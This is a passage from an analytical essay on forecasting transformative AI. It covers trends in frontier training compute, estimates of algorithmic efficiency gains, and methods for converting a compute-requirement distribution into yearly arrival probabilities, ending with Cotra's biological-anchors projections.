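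World computing capacity is a poor guide to the size of next year's record training run, but it does indicate well what developers can sustain over a decade. A developer's own stock of computing hardware is a better guide to what it could train if it wanted to, which is close to the quantity we need to compare with a distribution over compute requirements.

### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training with a smaller model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows and now consists largely of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

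Reasoning training, the new stage, improved models with much less compute than further pretraining would have needed. In an essay written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. With reasoning training and more time to reason, the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have made almost no difference. By contrast, GPT-4.5 used a large pretraining run, and its results were disappointing. Josh You thinks OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

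OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimate in Transformer, the company had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and training GPT-5 with the 10^27 FLOP needed to keep to the old pattern would have taken at least 200,000, probably more. Even at Grok 4's average speed, 200,000 chips would have needed more than 100 days. OpenAI would have had to commit around half its chips for three months while also needing them for experiments and answering users. The old pattern of a hundredfold increase every two years requires tenfold growth a year, which You considers unrealistic. Spreading the same increase over three years would require a little under fivefold growth a year.

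The shortage arose partly because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The returns to reasoning training would also shrink as developers spent more on it. Both are reasons to treat GPT-5 as a pause in one company's scaling. xAI had released Grok 4 a month earlier with about eight times GPT-4.5's compute, so the industry's largest training runs had not shrunk.

With Grok 4, the model with the most compute was no longer clearly the best. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Since then, the size of a developer's flagship model has been a much weaker indicator of how quickly the developer is advancing.

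### How large were the models of 2026?

Outside estimates of training compute for the largest models of 2026 went up to about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) gave an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP, less than a tenth as much, for most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. Kaplan added that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP and that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

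In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10^26 FLOP, using 8-bit arithmetic on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. The new guess is 25,000 H100s and 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about half as many operations per second in 16-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, so with half as many chips the estimate falls to a quarter, roughly 7.5×10^25 FLOP. A change of number format can therefore look like 0.3 OOMs of growth or decline, and it may account for some of the supposed growth in compute between models.

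Kaplan's statement covers most of the released models, but the exceptions could be the biggest ones. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 FLOP for its Mythos and Fable models, and considers 3×10^26 for the first Fable 5. Anthropic also has stronger unreleased models. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) notes that the lowest point on the company's pretraining curve belongs to a system it uses only internally. A forecaster should count such a system, since the frontier includes unreleased models.

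Other developers may use more training compute than Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who disclosed the company's figure, believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. But the disclosure does weaken the high estimates, because some of them depended on similar guesses about prices, chips and model sizes. Estimates that infer compute from test scores are also too high when a developer has unusually good algorithms, because its models score well for the compute they used.

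If Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP is still the record, then physical training compute at the frontier has not grown since July 2025. If someone has trained a model with 1.3×10^27 FLOP, it has grown by 0.41 OOMs in about 17 months, or 0.29 OOMs a year. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 5×10^27 FLOP by now. Unless a developer has kept a much larger run secret, recent growth has been well below the trend since 2020.

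The probability in the running example differs by only 2.8 percentage points between the two possible records. Kaplan's disclosure matters more for estimating how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms. If developers reached the same capabilities with less compute than forecasters thought, they must have gained more from something else. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan credits algorithmic progress.

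### What to count as training compute

When pretraining accounted for 90–99% of total training compute, a forecaster's choice of what else to include hardly mattered. Epoch AI now adds pretraining and post-training compute without weighting them, and leaves out supporting work such as generating synthetic data. Other counting rules are defensible and can give very different growth rates.

Total training compute should include reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning compute can grow that quickly only while the amounts are small. If pretraining compute stays constant and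 reinforcement learning compute rises from 1% of it to an equal amount, the total grows by 0.30 OOMs. Leaving out reinforcement learning would miss that growth, but extrapolating it separately would soon predict more compute than developers own.

An unweighted sum still treats pretraining and reinforcement learning as equally useful per FLOP. Kaplan's figures show how much their usefulness can differ. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Weighting reinforcement learning more heavily would fit such results better, but nobody knows the right weight, and it probably changes with scale. It is simpler to leave FLOP unweighted and treat the difference as an efficiency gain.

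**Synthetic data** is training data that models generate. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it took compute equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case. Counting this adds only about 0.1 OOMs to the total. The compute is harder to estimate when models also filter data or build practice environments, as they did for the Chinese model Kimi K2. Reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also need compute.

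**Distillation** can change measured training compute by more than an OOM. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Counting only the small model would understate the compute by 1.5 OOMs. A forecast about new capabilities should count the large "teacher" model's compute once, rather than again in full for every smaller model that learns from it. Distillation also affects how to interpret the Claude figures, because some of the ability of a model trained with under 10^26 FLOP may come from a larger one.

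The table shows the effect on a hypothetical developer, with compute in units of 10^24 FLOP. In the first year, it trains a model with 100 units of pretraining, 2 of reinforcement learning and 3 of synthetic data. A year later, it uses 80, 60 and 20 units respectively, and distils the new model from a teacher model that took 300 units to train.

| What the forecaster counts | First year | Second year | OOMs per year |
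|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100 | 80 | −0.10 |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 102 | 140 | 0.14 |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 105 | 160 | 0.18 |
| The same, plus the teacher | 105 | 460 | 0.64 |

The developer's compute either falls by a fifth or more than quadruples. Most of that gap comes from the teacher model, so if a forecaster can find out only one thing about a new model, it should be whether its developer distilled it from a bigger one.

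**Compute used for answering** grows with every task users give a model, so including it would make the model's "training" compute rise with its popularity. Ignoring it completely is also misleading, because models often do better when they can think for longer or use more tools. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. A forecaster comparing models from different years should therefore hold answering compute fixed, or at least report it beside the training compute. Otherwise gains from longer thinking will look like gains from better algorithms.

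### Is training compute still worth measuring?

The obvious alternative is to track pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it to coordinate the pace of AI progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought loss was better than compute alone for this purpose, because so much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency. Loss does reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms, which FLOP counts miss.

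But loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, and each company measures it on its own data, so figures can't be compared across companies. Its relation to capability may also be unstable. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability have not sped up to match. A compute-based forecast mainly has to project its measure from budgets and chip production, and loss is hard to project that way.

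Training compute is a practical measure because developers allocate most of it in advance, outsiders can check it against chips and electricity, and it is roughly comparable across companies. Epoch AI still expects new capabilities to appear first among the models with the most compute. Kaplan's disclosure makes that less certain for any particular year, but it doesn't show that a developer could have done as well with a tenth of the compute for its whole research programme. Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling every year while it trained these relatively small models. That spending presumably had benefits, likely including better algorithms, which take many experiments to find.

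For these reasons, a forecaster should measure growth in physical compute from record runs and developers' total stocks, and give little weight to the compute of the latest popular model. The long-term record supports growth of 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs a year. The stocks of two leading developers have grown by about 0.65 to 0.8 OOMs a year, and world capacity by 0.4. Since Grok 4, the record run has grown more slowly than any of these. A central value of 0.6 OOMs, or fourfold, a year seems reasonable for the near term, falling to 0.4 if developers stop increasing the share of the world's chips they devote to their biggest runs. In the running example, growth in physical compute alone covers 4 percentage points of probability a year at the central rate and 2.7 at the slower one.

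## Measuring algorithmic progress

A forecaster has to express the gains from better algorithms in OOMs a year to add them to the 0.6 OOMs a year from physical compute. These gains are much harder to measure than physical compute. Published estimates range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers measure different things.

### From a halving time to OOMs a year

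The usual method is to fix a level of capability, such as a score on a test, and track how much training compute later models need to reach it. Suppose the first model to reach some score takes 10^24 FLOP to train, and the compute needed halves every eight months. After two years it has halved three times, so a new model needs only 1.25×10^23 FLOP. For a halving time of h months,

yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

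Dividing 3.6 by the halving time in months gives OOMs a year, as with doubling times. A halving time of eight months gives 0.45 OOMs a year, or a factor of 2.8. A threefold yearly gain is 0.48 OOMs, which means a halving time of about seven and a half months.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a simple example of algorithmic progress. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. But the contest measures time, so it also rewards doing the same arithmetic faster. Byrnes (2026) notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that one record gained 9% just from a newer version of PyTorch, a common software library.

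Nobody runs such a contest for frontier models, so researchers have to infer algorithmic progress from whatever models companies release, often with only rough estimates of their training compute.

### The main estimates

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute it took to train an image classifier to match AlexNet, the network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012. They found that this amount fell 44-fold over seven years, the figure Davidson later used. It halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

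Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made the standard estimate for language models in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year. They assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Ho has since called this assumption clearly false, and in an overview for Epoch AI he accepts that correcting it might lower the estimated growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by as much as a factor of nine.

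Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid a different problem, which is that most tests become too easy within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The slope k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. To estimate it, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

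That result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold gain per year, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on a combined index of tests, Scher finds the models that set successive records for reaching that score with the least compute, and fits a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on a weighted average that gives more weight to the scores Scher trusts most.

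| What the estimate covers | Period | Factor per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers matching AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| Pretraining of language models | 2012–2023 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Frontier models, 38 benchmarks combined | Up to 2025 | 6 | 0.77 |
| Catching up with a past score, median | 2023–2025 | 16 | 1.2 |
| Catching up with a past score, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 60 | 1.8 |

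The margins of error are very wide. The 95% interval for the threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64, and the sixfold estimate could be anything from 1 to 50. Scher's own best guess for catching up is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's is tenfold for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he adds that his answer might be different on another day.

### Catching up and moving ahead

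Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. A forecast of transformative AI needs frontier progress, which is how much improved methods raise the capability developers can reach with a given amount of compute. Frontier progress is harder to observe, because measuring it requires knowing what the methods of 2023 would have achieved with the compute of 2025, and nobody ran that experiment. The closest substitute is a family of models trained in the same way at different sizes, which is why Ho and colleagues relied on Llama.

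Catching up is probably faster than getting there first. Followers know that the goal is possible, and they can train on the outputs of the model that first reached it. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* argues that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months because competitors can copy a model's data through its public interface, but not its training tricks.

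Catch-up estimates can also be too high when the leading model used compute inefficiently. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Ho notes that GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. The gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got, not because algorithms improved fivefold in July 2025. Such cases don't fully explain Scher's high estimates, though. When he left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, two models that critics considered similarly inefficient, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell only to 44-fold.

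The sixfold estimate is more relevant to a forecast about the frontier than either of Scher's. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, although developers often don't disclose distillation.

### What counts as training, and which test

The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses most of what developers gained from reasoning training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined capability index. A measure based on pretraining loss would show almost no progress. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the gap is 0.74 units, and at their average k, closing it through compute alone would have taken about 80 times as much. The 80-fold figure overstates the gain from better algorithms, because o3 also had extra reinforcement learning compute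 and does far more computation before it answers.

The same problem affects whole periods. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, even though its models became much more capable. The much faster fall mentioned earlier began in February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, compared with 0.022 a year before.

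Loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods, so the sudden change does not show that algorithmic progress became seven times faster. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, a forecaster should average over the slow and fast periods instead of extrapolating from the latest one.

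Separate evidence suggests that capabilities have accelerated. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR investigated Anthropic and found that its models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The largest training run has grown slowly over roughly the same period, so better methods probably account for much of the acceleration.

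Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the choice of test. When reasoning models arrived, progress accelerated on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, but continued along its earlier linear trend on the fourth, WeirdML. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Measuring efficiency on WeirdML would therefore have shown slower progress than measuring it on the other three.

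### Gains that grow with scale

All the yearly factors above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with old and new methods. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model encodes word order, and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

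Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data, both of which matter more in larger runs.

A gain grows with scale whenever the new method has a steeper scaling law. If the old method's excess loss falls as F^(−α) and the new one's as F^(−β), the new method's efficiency gain in a run of F FLOP is proportional to

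F^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every size. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing as developers scale up, even if nobody invents anything else.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP and get a total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold.

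Based on this work, Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably given less than a tenfold gain in total, or about 30% a year. He also doubts the guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold a year. That rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds unbelievable for models that have been transformers throughout. Amodei may only have meant the current rate, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models.

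Ho finds the evidence for scale dependence suggestive but not decisive. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so applying them to frontier runs means extending the curves by five or more OOMs. Scale dependence also can't easily explain why models kept improving while training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data explains that more naturally.

### Can we add the two kinds of OOMs?

Adding algorithmic OOMs to physical ones is exactly right only if the efficiency gain doesn't depend on the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues show that the error can be large when it does. If developers train ever larger "mixture of experts" transformers, in which only part of the network processes each word, the efficiency gain over an LSTM grows 63% a year, or 0.21 OOMs, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold.

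The right figure depends on the algorithms that the compute requirement assumes. The 0.21 OOMs per year belong in the sum if the forecaster states the requirement for LSTMs, but not if the requirement assumes the transformers of 2025, because it then already includes the better scaling law. Including them by mistake for five years adds 1.05 OOMs, which raises the probability in the running example by 7 percentage points.

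Scale-dependent efficiency gains also shrink when compute grows more slowly. In this example, physical compute grows about 4.1-fold (0.61 OOMs) a year and efficiency relative to an LSTM grows 0.21 OOMs, so each OOM of physical compute brings roughly a third of an OOM in efficiency. If physical growth slows to 0.4 OOMs a year, the efficiency gain falls to about 0.14 OOMs, but someone who projected compute and efficiency separately would still add 0.21.

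Two simpler errors also make the sum too large. One is multiplying gains that overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested several improvements individually, including the transformer, and the gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but using all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. The other error, which Byrnes suspects in Amodei's estimate, is counting better use of hardware twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and, because a larger number is harder to coordinate, they run at 40% of their maximum speed instead of 60%. If its engineers get them back to 60%, that looks like a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but a forecaster who counts the FLOP that chips actually perform has already included it in physical compute.

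An error in k cancels out of a forecast if the forecaster uses the same k to estimate both the effective compute required and the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, which equals 1.2 OOMs of effective compute a year if k is 0.20 and 2.0 if k is 0.12. But a lower k also means that any further rise in capability takes more OOMs. A rise of two units, about three and a half times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, would take 4.3 OOMs with the higher k and 7.2 with the lower, but 3.6 years with either. The error does not cancel in the running example because its 12-OOM range doesn't depend on k, so pairing that range with a very high estimate of algorithmic progress can make the forecast too early.

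### How much of it is data?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet Ho points out that their designs are not that different. Better training data could explain much of the gap.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this with public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests rather than their loss, which would not have been a fair measure because the models had learned from different text. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold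 in six years, or 0.27 OOMs a year.

Byrnes gets a similar figure from nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He guesses that the 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), engineering for particular chips (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Only the better algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, together by 40-fold in seven years, or 0.23 OOMs a year.

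Both figures are well below the estimated sixfold annual gain at the frontier. Scale-dependent methods, private data and reasoning training may explain the difference, or the estimate may be wrong.

Data gains found in small models may not hold in large ones. Patel and Han argue that a small model has limited capacity, so it benefits a lot from careful filtering, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think their experiment undervalues model improvements, because many of these let developers train on much larger clusters without the run breaking down, which doesn't measurably reduce the compute needed at 10^19 FLOP.

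Distillation also makes algorithmic progress harder to measure, because it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities without showing how much a better model would need. Training on synthetic data written by a larger model has the same effect. Researchers can exclude models they know to be distilled, but they can't trace every piece of text in a training set back to the model that produced it.

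### Will the gains carry over to transformative AI?

Every estimate of algorithmic progress uses tasks that current models can already do, at least in part. Developers choose many improvements because they raise scores on such tasks, so progress on these tasks may be faster than on the unknown mix of abilities that transformative AI needs. Cotra and Davidson both lowered their estimates partly for this reason.

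Expert data is an example. *The sample efficiency black hole* describes companies hiring hundreds of specialists for each skill, including formatting Word documents and writing realistic reports on mergers. Such data may greatly reduce the compute needed to learn those skills without helping with jobs that nobody has written examples for. If every occupation needs its own collection, the measured gain is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to automate the whole economy. Ho makes only a slight allowance for this problem because models do generalise to some extent.

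Other gains could be larger in a transformative training run than they are today, and methods that look worthless now may become useful with larger models. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have done little for GPT-2. It became worthwhile once GPT-4 could use written reasoning productively, and OpenAI says this ability led it to develop reasoning models.

Some improvements can't sensibly be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. Byrnes gives the examples of tools, images and the techniques that let a model handle very long inputs. A model that can read only a few pages at a time can't keep track of a month-long project, however well it predicts the next word, and multiplying its training compute by a hundred wouldn't obviously fix that. A single figure for effective compute can therefore leave out the change that makes a long task possible.

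For forecasting, the sixfold estimate has the most suitable design because it concerns the frontier and includes some reasoning models. If about a third of its OOMs fail to carry over, 0.5 a year remain, close to the threefold gain used in the illustrations so far. That discount is a judgement, and capabilities have recently grown while the record run has grown little, which is a reason to take the full 0.8 seriously. The small-scale experiments support a slow case of about 0.25. Adding 0.6 OOMs of physical growth to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 gives 0.85, 1.1 and 1.4 OOMs of effective compute a year. In the running example, the frontier would then cover 5.7, 7.3 or 9.3 percentage points of probability each year.

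## Converting the distribution into dates

The probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year is the number of OOMs by which frontier training compute grows that year, multiplied by the probability assigned to each OOM. If compute grows by 1.1 OOMs in 2027 and the distribution assigns 6.7% to each, the probability for 2027 is about 7%. Forecasters spend most of their effort estimating those two numbers, but how they combine them can also move a forecast by years.

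### The formula

Let x(t) be the base-10 logarithm of the frontier's effective compute at time t, and let F(x) be the probability that the compute requirement is 10^x FLOP or less. Both have to assume the algorithms of the same reference year. If somebody succeeds as soon as there is enough compute, transformative AI arrives by time t exactly when the requirement is at or below the frontier, so

P(by t) = F(x(t))

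The probability per year is the derivative of this, which by the chain rule is

p(t) = f(x(t)) × x′(t)

Here f is the probability per OOM at the frontier's current position, and x′ is the frontier's speed in OOMs per year. The yearly probability can therefore rise because developers speed up or because the frontier enters a part of the distribution where f is higher. If the probability is spread evenly over a range of OOMs, only the speed matters until the frontier reaches the end of the range. With the bell curve described earlier, the yearly probability climbs from about 2% in the first year to nearly 12% in the sixth, even at a constant 1.08 OOMs per year.

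Other published models use the same conversion. Users of Epoch AI's interactive model can adjust investment in training, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement. Investment and price-performance determine the physical FLOP available each year, which algorithmic progress converts into effective FLOP. The model then compares effective FLOP with the requirement to calculate a probability for each year.

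### The running example at constant speed

Suppose physical training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, or 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 OOMs. Each OOM adds 6.7 percentage points of probability, so each year adds 7.2. Starting from the end of 2026, the frontier takes just under seven years to advance the 7.5 OOMs needed to reach 50%, so the median falls at the end of 2033. It covers the whole range in 11.1 years, so the probability reaches 80% in early 2038.

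| Year | OOMs crossed by the end of the year | Probability of arrival by then | Probability for that year, judged in 2026 | Chance for that year if nothing has arrived before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.1 | 7% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 2029 | 3.2 | 22% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| 2031 | 5.4 | 36% | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| 2033 | 7.6 | 50% | 7.2% | 12.7% |
| 2035 | 9.7 | 65% | 7.2% | 17.0% |
| 2037 | 11.9 | 79% | 7.2% | 25.6% |

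Judged from 2026, the probability that transformative AI arrives in 2031 is 7.2%. If it has not arrived by the start of 2031, the probability for that year rises to 10.1%, which is 7.2% divided by the 71% that remains after removing the 29% assigned to the previous four years. In general, the chance of arrival in a year, given no arrival so far, is the year's original probability divided by the probability left at its start.

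The two kinds of yearly chance are easy to mix up, but only the original probabilities add up to the total. Adding the conditional chances for 2027 to 2031 gives 43% instead of the correct 36%.

The dates depend heavily on how fast compute grows. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that once AI companies can no longer increase their funding, compute will grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold (0.15 OOMs) a year. If algorithms also stopped improving, the same distribution over compute requirements would give a 1% chance each year. The median would be 50 years away, and crossing the range would take 80 years.

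### Keeping the range in place

The running example puts its 12 OOMs "above the frontier", which should continue to mean the frontier at the time of the original forecast. If the forecaster instead restarts the range each January from that year's largest model, the median will be seven years away every time.

With a fixed range, each year without transformative AI removes 7.2% of the probability and moves the median of what remains half a year later. For example, if transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2031, the median is mid-2036, about four and a half years ahead. A forecaster whose median moves a full year later every year is either ignoring the evidence from the years without transformative AI or has learned something new about the compute requirement, which they should be able to explain.

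The calculation so far has counted time from the end of 2026, but Grok 4 appeared in July 2025. A stricter version starts the range at Grok 4. If nobody has used more physical compute since, better algorithms alone have moved the frontier about 0.7 OOMs. Removing those 0.7 OOMs from the distribution and renormalising it moves the median to about August 2033, four months earlier. The change is small because 0.7 OOMs is a small part of the range.

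### Would the method have predicted short timelines in any decade?

One objection to the method is that it could have made transformative AI seem close in any decade. A forecaster could have spread 80% of the probability over the dozen orders of magnitude above the largest computation of the day.

Until about 2010, the compute used in training runs grew roughly in line with Moore's law, doubling about every two years, or 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. It has grown much faster since. A forecaster who applied the running example's distribution in 1980 would have put the probability of transformative AI by 1990 at 10% and the median arrival date at 2030. At today's growth rate, the same distribution gives a 72% probability within a decade.

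Algorithms were also improving in those decades, which weakens the reply a little. In a passage reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's report describes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of algorithmic progress in six fields. One of Cotra's advisers thought the results were consistent with the compute needed for a fixed task halving every 13 to 36 months, or 0.10 to 0.28 OOMs a year. With this added to Moore's law, the 1980 forecaster would put the chance of arrival at between 17% and 29% per decade, still far from predicting that it was imminent.

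The objection is much stronger against a forecast made in 2012. Training AlexNet that year took roughly 5×10^17 FLOP, nine OOMs less than Grok 4. Algorithmic progress of threefold a year adds about six more OOMs by 2025. A forecaster who gave 80% to transformative AI arriving within 12 OOMs above AlexNet, the range in the running example, would have seen the frontier pass the top of that range around the end of 2022 without transformative AI.

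The mistake in that case is the choice of range. The running example ends at 5×10^38 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. That is close to Cotra's evolution anchor, whose median of 10^41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms converts to about 4×10^38 at threefold progress a year. A forecaster in 2012 with the same reasons for that upper end would have had 27 OOMs to cover. With a 3% probability in each, they would have given transformative AI about a 45% chance of arriving by 2025, and its absence would not refute that forecast. So the method passes the test only when something other than the current frontier sets the upper end, and a forecaster who picked 12 OOMs just because it seemed like a lot can't answer the objection.

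Forecasts that people actually made can provide another test. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists several that compared available computation with the brain's.

| Forecaster | Made in | Predicted date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | 41 |
| Kurzweil, and separately Shane Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Just under 30 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |

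Legg later co-founded DeepMind. All except Cotra counted the operations needed to run a brain rather than to train a model. The predicted dates cluster about 30 years after each forecast was made. Yudkowsky cites this pattern against Cotra and calls it "Platt's Law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Karnofsky responds in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the comparison does little to undermine Cotra's report.

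Karnofsky seems right about Kurzweil and Legg, whose late-2020s date still looks reasonable a quarter of a century later. Moravec's record is more worrying because his date moved 30 years later in the space of 11 years, as happens when a forecaster keeps raising the estimate of the compute required. Slower hardware progress can't explain the shift, since computers kept improving on schedule.

### Cotra's dates

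Cotra instead lowered the compute requirement each year as algorithms improve, and compared it with the physical compute that the richest developer could afford. The probability for a given year is the chance that the requirement has fallen below that amount. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency as the three inputs that determine when this happens.

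Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double every two years after that, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She assumed this GDP would grow 3% a year, and she based the ceiling on megaprojects such as the Apollo programme. She expected a dollar to buy 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that amount to double every two and a half years. For the medium-horizon anchor, her central one, she expected the compute requirement to halve every two years from 3×10^34 FLOP in 2020, falling by at most three OOMs in total.

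The table projects these inputs along straight lines on a logarithmic scale until they reach their limits.

| Year | Cost of the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Medium-horizon requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4×10^17 | 4×10^26 | 5×10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6×10^18 | 2×10^29 | 2×10^32 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10^20 | 5×10^31 | 3×10^31 |

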